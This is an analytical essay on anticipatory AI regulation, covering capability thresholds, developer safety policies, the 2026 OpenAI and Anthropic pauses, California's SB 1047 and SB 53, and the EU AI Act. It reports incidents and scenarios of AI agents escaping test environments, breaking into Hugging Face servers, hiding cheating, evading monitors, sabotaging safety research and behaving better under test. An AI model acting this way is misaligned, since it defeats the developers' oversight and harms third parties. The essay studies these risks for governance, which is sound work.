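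The hard part is choosing X. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a set of thresholds for the whole industry, starting with one on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the N words (or pieces of words) that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

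exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts better has a lower one. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and two companies can calculate it on the same hidden text. But it is a poor guide to what an agent will do, because developers can train a model further to carry out tasks, which may make it far more capable without improving its perplexity. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and developers will probably have to rely mainly on the others.

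Limits on access, such as those in the Playbook's deployment scheme, don't require anyone to agree on capabilities. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is more demanding than a test report because the developer has to give reasons for thinking the system is safe, and can't just point out that nobody has found a problem. Outside evaluators can examine any of the other four forms. A good recommendation would often combine several forms, for instance a safety case that relies on limited credentials, with an evaluator who tries to get around the limits.

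### Two thresholds for automated AI research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the threshold idea to AI agents that do AI research. Its recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. Its co-authors work at institutions in China, North America and elsewhere, which is unusual for this subject. Scientists had already called in 2024 for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but nobody had worked out what meaningful approval would involve.

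A company reaches Threshold One when its agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this by comparing two losses. The company has crossed the threshold if giving up the agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, they recommend, developers should:

- thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and judged to be safe, even where agents do much of this work;
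- have tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power, for example to start a training run that nobody approved.

The worry behind both is sabotage. An agent with goals of its own could plant data in its successor's training set, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour by another model. It could also use computing power meant for experiments to look for ways around its monitors.

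Threshold Two is crossed when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people of ordinary technical skill. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must also need "little compute", but this can be up to 100 times what the leading developers use for training. By the time the threshold is crossed, developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. Their security should also be good enough to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software.

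Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". This may have made agreement easier, but it leaves developers without a defined point at which to act. They list indicators for Threshold One, such as how much code agents write and how useful technical staff find the agents. They propose no specific metric for Threshold Two because they think the evidence is too hard to specify in advance.

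Threshold One, the point at which losing AI would slow a company more than losing half its staff, can at least be estimated. METR's point estimates for Anthropic in autumn 2026 imply that AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast, so removing it would reduce progress by 44% (1 − 1/1.8). If laying off half the staff reduced progress by 50%, the company would be just short of the threshold. But if the remaining half could still make 60% of the progress, because researchers often wait for the same computers, the loss would be only 40%, and the company would already have crossed the threshold. The calculation is crude because METR measured progress in capabilities, which is not quite the same as productivity, and compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when staff already used some AI. Giving up agents altogether would therefore probably reduce progress by more than 44%. The company seems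 to be near the threshold or past it.

Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A developer that started on the day they published, in April 2025, would not have most of these practices ready until after April 2027.

The second recommendation is the easiest to put into a usable form. The head of security could have someone secretly start a fake training run each month and record how long it takes staff to notice. A requirement to "thoroughly understand" something is much harder to check. An evaluator could ask engineers to explain, without consulting an AI system, how a safety test works, but somebody would still have to decide which answers are good enough.

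### The survey of 27 measures

Before choosing among such measures, an assessor would like to know which of them work. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. For each one, the experts stated how far they agreed that it would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, chemical to nuclear and other serious health risks, and discrimination. Three measures did best:

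- **Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information**, including near misses. Between 70% and 91% of the experts agreed that this would be effective, depending on the risk.
- **Risk assessments before deployment**, with 70% to 86%.
- **Audits by third parties before deployment**, with 62% to 87%. Almost two-thirds of the experts also put these audits among the ten measures they would combine.

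Red lines set by a third party, which would force a company to halt development or deployment, got between 51% and 78%. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

These figures are less encouraging than they look. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. In 2024, hardly any of the measures met these conditions. The experts also rated effectiveness without fully considering cost, so they could agree that a measure was effective without wanting anyone to adopt it. Only 76 of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and about six of them worked in industry. The four risks in the survey did not include loss of control, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

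The experts' comments are at least as useful as the percentages. Some worried that assessments made before development could become "assessment-washing", in which a company does a superficial assessment and uses it to justify training a dangerous model. Others doubted that anyone could forecast a model's abilities before training it. Many thought the value of these assessments would depend on who carried them out and what data they could see. A few said that large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones.

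The later Hugging Face incident took place while OpenAI was training and testing its agents, so an audit before deployment would have come too late to prevent it. The audits and assessments that the surveyed experts favoured most both happen at that stage. Assessments before training and internal use, which the experts distrusted more, now look more necessary, although no easier to do well.

Incident reporting has a better record. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But most of those organisations had presumably not noticed the activity, so outsiders may learn of an incident only if the developer looks for it.

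In a pilot review, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every such weakness affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this by late October, so the recommendation had an action and an owner but still lacked a check.

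In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi finds companies' risk reports enlightening and sometimes embarrassing for the companies, but he doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard to game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for its real policy. He also thinks that companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, the full employee-like access they promised.

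### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, the two best-known sets of if-then commitments were tested by real cases. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the versions before 2026, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

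Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without the earlier pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* summarizes the company's reason: it saw no point in pausing while everybody else carried on. The new policy relies on risk reports, external review and a roadmap of safety goals, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

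The old pledge was never quite as firm as it sounded. In another post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer accepts that people could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. An assessor who relied on the pledge in 2025 was therefore relying on a rule that Anthropic could change.

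OpenAI did apply a threshold. In August, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the top level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said the model had reached that level. It began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

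OpenAI's longer pauses in training had a different cause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Around the same time, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

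In the autumn, Anthropic postponed the first and longest stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei insisted that no incident caused the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He did not attribute it to crossing a threshold either.

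| 2026 | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Neither a threshold nor an incident; rivals had not made the same pledge |
| August | OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra | A prior threshold that the model might have reached |
| August | OpenAI paused frontier training | An incident |
| September | OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities but released the model | A prior threshold |
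| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | An incident |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results; no published threshold seems to have required it |
| November | Anthropic announced its training delay | Neither, by its own account |

OpenAI's threshold mostly led to tighter controls on one model, while incidents stopped training more broadly. The threshold still has some use, because restricting a dangerous ability is a sensible response, and a rule that halted all work whenever a model improved would not last long. But these cases offer little evidence that thresholds will stop a company before something goes wrong. The shelved release is more encouraging, because OpenAI seems to have found the fault in its own tests before customers had the model.

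Seven decisions by two companies are not much evidence, and several have more than one possible cause. Anthropic's delay, for example, may have been a response to METR's finding that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. METR published that finding on 20 November, ten days before Amodei's announcement. But the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. In the prospectus, Anthropic said the delay was to protect the model's trained parameters against theft.

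### The case for and against voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue first that companies can act quickly. OpenAI could stop its training runs without waiting for a hearing or a vote. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. No regulator could have organised that in 11 days, and few would have had the staff or access to try. Anthropic used its delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though an outsider can't tell how much that number matters without knowing how serious the issues were.

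In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that it works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi thinks this is a bad trade-off because the other companies have to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

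Competition is also the main objection to relying on such promises. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and uses this to argue for common standards, under which cautious developers would no longer fall behind.

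Agreement between companies is hard to reach, however. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought consensus might be difficult. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced measures and called on others to follow, but had not announced a joint pause.

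To keep AI from speeding up its own development too much, Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14 days. The difference suggests how much longer a company thinks it could wait if its competitors had to do the same. With four such models a year, 14-day waits add up to eight weeks and 60-day waits to about eight months, though research would slow by less than that because staff can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

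The other objection is that companies judge themselves. Tech Trenches questions how anyone outside Anthropic could verify the training delay, since outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training starts. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The blog is harsh, but it accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

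It would help to know whether the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is very weak evidence that investors saw no harm, because index funds had to buy the stock that day as it joined a major index.

Amodei writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and he wants legal duties on all developers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what voluntary measures are worth until such laws exist. They are probably worth most where a company has a commercial reason to act anyway, such as preventing the theft of its models, and least where caution mainly benefits other people.

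An assessor can reduce the problem of self-assessment by basing the check on information the company has already handed over. One of the 27 measures in the survey was for developers to register large training runs and their planned safeguards with a public authority in advance. If Anthropic had registered a start date in November, an outsider could have confirmed the delay by comparing two dates.

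## Putting anticipation into policy and law

Developers can revise their own policies whenever they like, so advocates of early action on uncontrollable AI also appeal to governments. These advocates have described the danger in several ways, and some of the measures they asked for are now law.

### How the appeals changed

The Austrian Parliament's *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Existential risks of artificial intelligence", 2018) is a two-page briefing that technology assessors wrote for members of parliament and updated in November 2022. Despite its title, the text never mentions extinction. The assessors list three open questions: what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, which goals they will pursue, and how this will affect people and society. They think systems may soon learn so much, so fast, that political control will seem impossible. They see the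 political problem as how to steer a process whose outcome nobody can foresee, but they make no recommendations.

Also in 2022, Karl von Wendt appealed to scientists and politicians in Germany and the EU. He mostly avoided the word "superintelligence" and wrote about uncontrollable AI, meaning AI that can get around nearly every human attempt to correct or restrict it. This made the warning harder to dismiss, because a reader who thinks human-level AI is a century away can still accept that a system could defeat its operators in one particular conflict without matching humans at everything. Citing expert surveys, von Wendt put the chance that human-level AI would be possible before 2040 at roughly 25%, and argued that a careful risk manager should plan for the early date. He mainly wanted research, and complained that he knew of no EU institute studying the problem. The Karlsruhe project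 began about two years later.

The open letters of 2023 reached far more people. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer paused. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy to do because it didn't call for any specific action.

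Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposed specific measures in response to the warning about extinction. He wrote the paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, although the published version is dated 2025. He wanted a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, the usual measure of how much computing goes into a model. Only one international laboratory would be exempt. Developers of models somewhat below the limit would have to prove that they were safe, and regulators would practise emergency shutdowns, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti cited polls showing support for strict control, one of which his own campaign group commissioned. At the summit, governments acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm and posed problems of control, but they did not agree on any limit.

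In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) returned to the language of control. Their consensus paper, which has 25 signatories, mentions extinction once, at the end of a list of possible outcomes, and is mostly about losing control of autonomous systems. They also insist that governments can deal with present and future harms together. Their central proposal is for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Like a company's if-then commitment, such a policy can win support from people who disagree about the pace of progress.

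The paper by Bengio and colleagues has two weak points. They say that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early, but they give no calculation, and whether this is true depends on how likely the harm is. They also concede that current tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous capability, so a law that relies on tests may take effect too late. To address this, they propose building in large safety margins, making developers prove that a model is safe, and giving auditors access from the start of development.

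### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The two bills are about the closest anyone has come to an experiment on how to present anticipatory rules, though they fall well short of one.

SB 1047 was openly about future harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which supported the bill, described its subject as catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill's opening findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), are milder, referring to threats that "future development" of AI may make possible.

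In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the public might feel safer than it was. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks, regardless of where it was used. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe. But he said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which presumably means evidence of where their capabilities are heading, so he was in effect asking for better anticipation.

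In a press release from the California State Senate, one of the bill's sponsors called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". Newsom asked a group of academics for a policy framework. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
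| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before training | Developer must be able to shut the model down and have a written safety protocol | No separate duty |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report |
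| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Who can change the computing threshold | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature, after yearly advice |

SB 53 gives loss of control more prominence than its failed predecessor, SB 1047. The findings of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI, and the law defines catastrophic risk partly through incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. The findings of SB 1047 mention human control only in passing and concentrate on weapons. This comparison suggests that talk of losing control is not enough to make a bill fail, and it doesn't fit well with the explanation that SB 53 succeeded because its supporters talked about transparency instead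 of future catastrophes.

Newsom had also objected to thresholds based on size, but he then signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The biggest change was in what developers have to do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed the new bill itself before the final vote. For example, they dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the amended bill, but several trade associations still opposed it or wanted further changes.

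Nobody can separate the effect of the wording from that of the weaker duties, and AI also changed a good deal in the year between the two bills. The state senate had passed both almost unanimously, by 32 to 1 and 37 to 0, so the comparison is between two decisions by one governor. A proper test would show legislators the same duties under different descriptions, much as Hoes and Gilardi varied headlines for the public. The contrast does show that politicians will pass a law that mentions loss of control before a lasting case of it has occurred, at least when the law requires little of developers.

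SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did, which matters for early warning because it leaves out many of the smaller cases that assessors could learn from. SB 1047 covered a model that acted without a user's request and thereby demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows, so their case would have to qualify under another heading, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That heading excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to hide their cheating, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it applies.

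SB 53 is stronger on what happens inside companies. Large developers have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, so outsiders will have to rely on that office to notice a pattern.

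New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 after late amendments. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315.

### Devices for an unknown future

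The EU AI Act is a more elaborate attempt to write rules for models that nobody has built yet. It has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. It combines several legal devices that other lawmakers could also use.

The first is a **threshold** that triggers extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act defines narrowly as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Since nobody can measure those capabilities before training, the Act presumes them in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can work out in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold, and an inspector can check the figure without understanding the model.

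The drawback of a computing threshold is that computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Miotti wanted an international body to keep adjusting his proposed limit for this reason. The EU presumption can also cover harmless models, so a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it finds equally capable. This power addresses part of Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, although the Commission can use it only after someone has noticed the smaller model.

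Lawmakers can also require developers to write risk scenarios and forecasts. The EU does this through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

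The Code lists four risks that every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class must assess, including loss of control. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. It also sets risk levels in advance, mainly by capability, and decides which it will accept. The developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

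This is close to the trajectory analysis that Newsom said SB 1047 lacked. A dated forecast also gives the regulator time to prepare, and anyone who can see it can later check its accuracy. But developers write the scenarios, choose the levels and make the forecasts. A company that doesn't want to slow down has a reason to place the next level far away. Much of the material goes only to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so outsiders can't easily compare different companies' forecasts.

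**Expert alerts** give the regulator a source of information other than the developer. Under Article 90 of the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts (not the UN panel of similar name) can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons, but it can send an alert before any accident has happened. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model itself.

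Under Article 90, the Commission can decide to do nothing about an alert, and it has no deadline for deciding. The experts can raise an alert only about something they have seen. They can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on their behalf, but they will usually need some suspicion before they know what to ask for. If METR had been on such a panel in June 2026, its finding about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol could have supported an alert, although a tendency to cheat on software tasks might not have counted as a concrete risk to the whole EU.

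**Powers to amend** let an executive body change technical parts of a law without a new act of parliament. The Commission can change the computing threshold and the criteria for designating models through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. An ordinary amendment can take years. In the policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues, 78% of the experts called such updates important for keeping the Act useful, second only to money and staff for enforcement.

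The power is useful only if somebody uses it, and lobbyists will focus on whoever holds it. Legislators also tend to keep the most contested part for themselves. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the minimum cost of $100 million. As training got cheaper, a dangerous model could have fallen below that minimum, and the agency could not have included it. SB 53 gives the executive even less power, since California's Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its criteria for doing so are sensible, and include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify this.

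A **scheduled review** ensures that a law is reconsidered even if nobody is campaigning to change it. Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing. A report on the whole Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. A capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and about 4,000-fold in four years. The yearly review may keep up with such growth, but it doesn't cover the rules on systemic risk. Updating those sooner depends on the power to amend, or on the Commission proposing a change ahead of schedule.

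**Sunset clauses** go further, because the law lapses on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. They protect well against false alarms, since supporters have to show that the danger still justifies the law. But a law can also lapse because the legislature is deadlocked or has lost interest. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 when Congress let its ten-year term run out, and nobody had to prove that it had failed. For a harm that can't be undone, it seems safer to make renewal the default. The EU does roughly this with the Commission's power to amend the AI Act, which lasts five years and is then renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

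In a **regulatory sandbox**, a company tries out a new system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The regulator learns how the technology works, and the company learns what the rules mean in practice. Under the EU Act, participants who follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith don't face fines, but they must still pay for any damage to others. Only half of the experts in the Delphi study by Ojanen and colleagues considered sandboxes important for keeping the Act up to date, the lowest share for any of the six options. Sandboxes seem even less useful against loss of control. The companies that volunteer are probably not the most worrying ones, a national regulator can't easily supervise a frontier model, and legal supervision doesn't prevent an AI agent from escaping the technical environment meant to contain it.

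### The law in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. Developers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. Four months of enforcement are too few to judge whether the Commission will use its powers firmly.

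The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The duties now due in December 2027 had been due on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force.

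The postponement does not change the rules on systemic risk, so it has little direct effect on loss of control. But it shows how an anticipatory law can fail before its duties apply. The technical standards for companies were not ready in time, and the Commission cited this as a reason for delay. A legislature that passes a duty years ahead also has to make sure that someone writes the standards in time. Otherwise, companies that prepared early will have spent money for nothing, and they may wait next time.

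### One imagined model

An example shows how these rules fit together. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter and token, so the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25.

This is nearly five times the EU threshold. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. It could argue that the model is an exception, but that argument would be hard to believe for a model meant to work as a coding agent.

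The developer's safety framework sets out levels of risk for loss of control. The developer refuses to accept the level at which agents evade their monitors in at least 5 of every 1,000 realistic runs, and it forecasts a 40% chance that one of its models will reach this level by the end of 2027. It also writes scenarios, such as one in which an agent uses a customer's credentials to start programs on another company's servers.

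In tests, the new model evades its monitor in 4 of 1,000 runs. That is below the limit, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 9 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Under the Code, developers should leave a safety margin and allow for uncertainty, so this developer shouldn't release the model yet. It narrows the agent's permissions and improves the monitor, and an outside evaluator then finds one evasion in 2,000 runs. The true rate is now probably below 2.4 in 1,000. The developer accepts this level of risk, sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning, and releases the model.

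Three months later, an agent working for a customer breaks into another company's servers. If this is a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer has five days under the Code to send the AI Office a first report. Meanwhile, university researchers publish evidence that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The scientific panel concludes that this undermines the figure of one in 2,000 and sends a qualified alert. The Commission asks for the test records, runs its own evaluation, and could eventually require further safeguards or order the developer to withdraw the model.

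California law wouldn't require any of this. The model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 53 doesn't apply unless later training raises the total above that threshold. The state encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

The EU procedure worked in this story because the tests were realistic enough to find the first four evasions and outsiders could study the model after its release. If the agent had broken out during training, as OpenAI's agents did, the regulator would have had less basis for acting. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Code partly fills this gap because its signatories are expected to assess risks throughout development, but a developer that hasn't signed could argue that the duty begins later. Lawmakers worried about loss of control should probably close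 this gap first. California's rule on internal use is one model, although it would be better with a fixed schedule and a lower threshold for reporting incidents.

### Do anticipatory rules protect the big companies?

Critics have long argued that rules about future catastrophes favor the companies that are already ahead. Large developers can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new competitor may not be able to. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.01% at one with $50 billion.

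The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and in 2024 the Assembly committee made a similar point in defence of SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Such limits protect start-ups, but not a company that has just grown past them and has to compete with one a hundred times its size. Another problem with exemptions is that a small company can build a dangerous model. The California legislature acknowledges this in SB 53 and says that further legislation may be necessary if that happens.

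Lobbying records are poor evidence on this question. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could mean that the company cares about safety, that the law mostly describes what it already does, or that it wants its rivals to bear the same costs. The trade associations that opposed both bills count large technology companies among their members, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the criticism. Incumbents may still benefit, because SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the companies already in the market largely decide what these are.

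Meta objected to SB 1047 on different grounds. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer warned that the bill would endanger open-source models that start-ups use, "rely on standards that do not exist" and add to a patchwork of rules. The Assembly committee replied to fears about open-source models by pointing out that developers would only need to be able to shut down copies they controlled. That answers the fear of a built-in off switch, but before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm, and nobody can supervise what strangers do with a downloaded copy. Someone worried about irreversible decisions would say that this is a good reason to be careful before publishing the parameters. Both sides recognise that developers cannot control downloaded copies,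 but they disagree about who should bear the risk.

The point about missing standards was fair in 2024, and the EU's postponement suggests it still is for high-risk systems. The Code of Practice now supplies a standard for frontier models, though companies had a large part in the consultations on it. California partly addresses the patchwork by letting its Office of Emergency Services accept reports that a developer makes under a federal rule, if that rule is at least as strict as the state's own.

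### Do they aim at the wrong risk?

Other critics accept the need for strong rules but think lawmakers have chosen the wrong danger. Several experts in the Delphi study by Ojanen and colleagues said they worried more about near-term and medium-term harm to society than about the "long-term existential risk narrative". The panel's most frequently chosen risk to democratic societies was the concentration of power, which 55% selected. If that majority is right, a law that sets standards only the richest companies can meet might make the main problem worse.

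Bengio and colleagues reply that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. This is plainly true of some measures, such as incident reports, whistleblower protection and access for auditors, which help regulators look for both discrimination and agents that evade their monitors. It is much less true of tests for self-copying. Even if talk of extinction doesn't distract the public from present harms, the time people spend running these tests is not available for examining biased hiring software.

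A law's definitions can also exclude risks that its drafters took seriously. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars in damage. A gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI, might never produce such an incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes effects on society as a whole, but the Code's procedure still applies to one developer and one model at a time.

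One expert surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues remarked that the EU AI Act took years to draft and that many people still found it rushed. Another warned that unsafe practices could become established in the market while lawmakers wait. This is the evidence dilemma again, and the legal devices only ease it. They limit the damage from a wrong rule, provided that someone has the job of noticing the mistake and the power to correct it. In the same survey, 81% of the experts expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.
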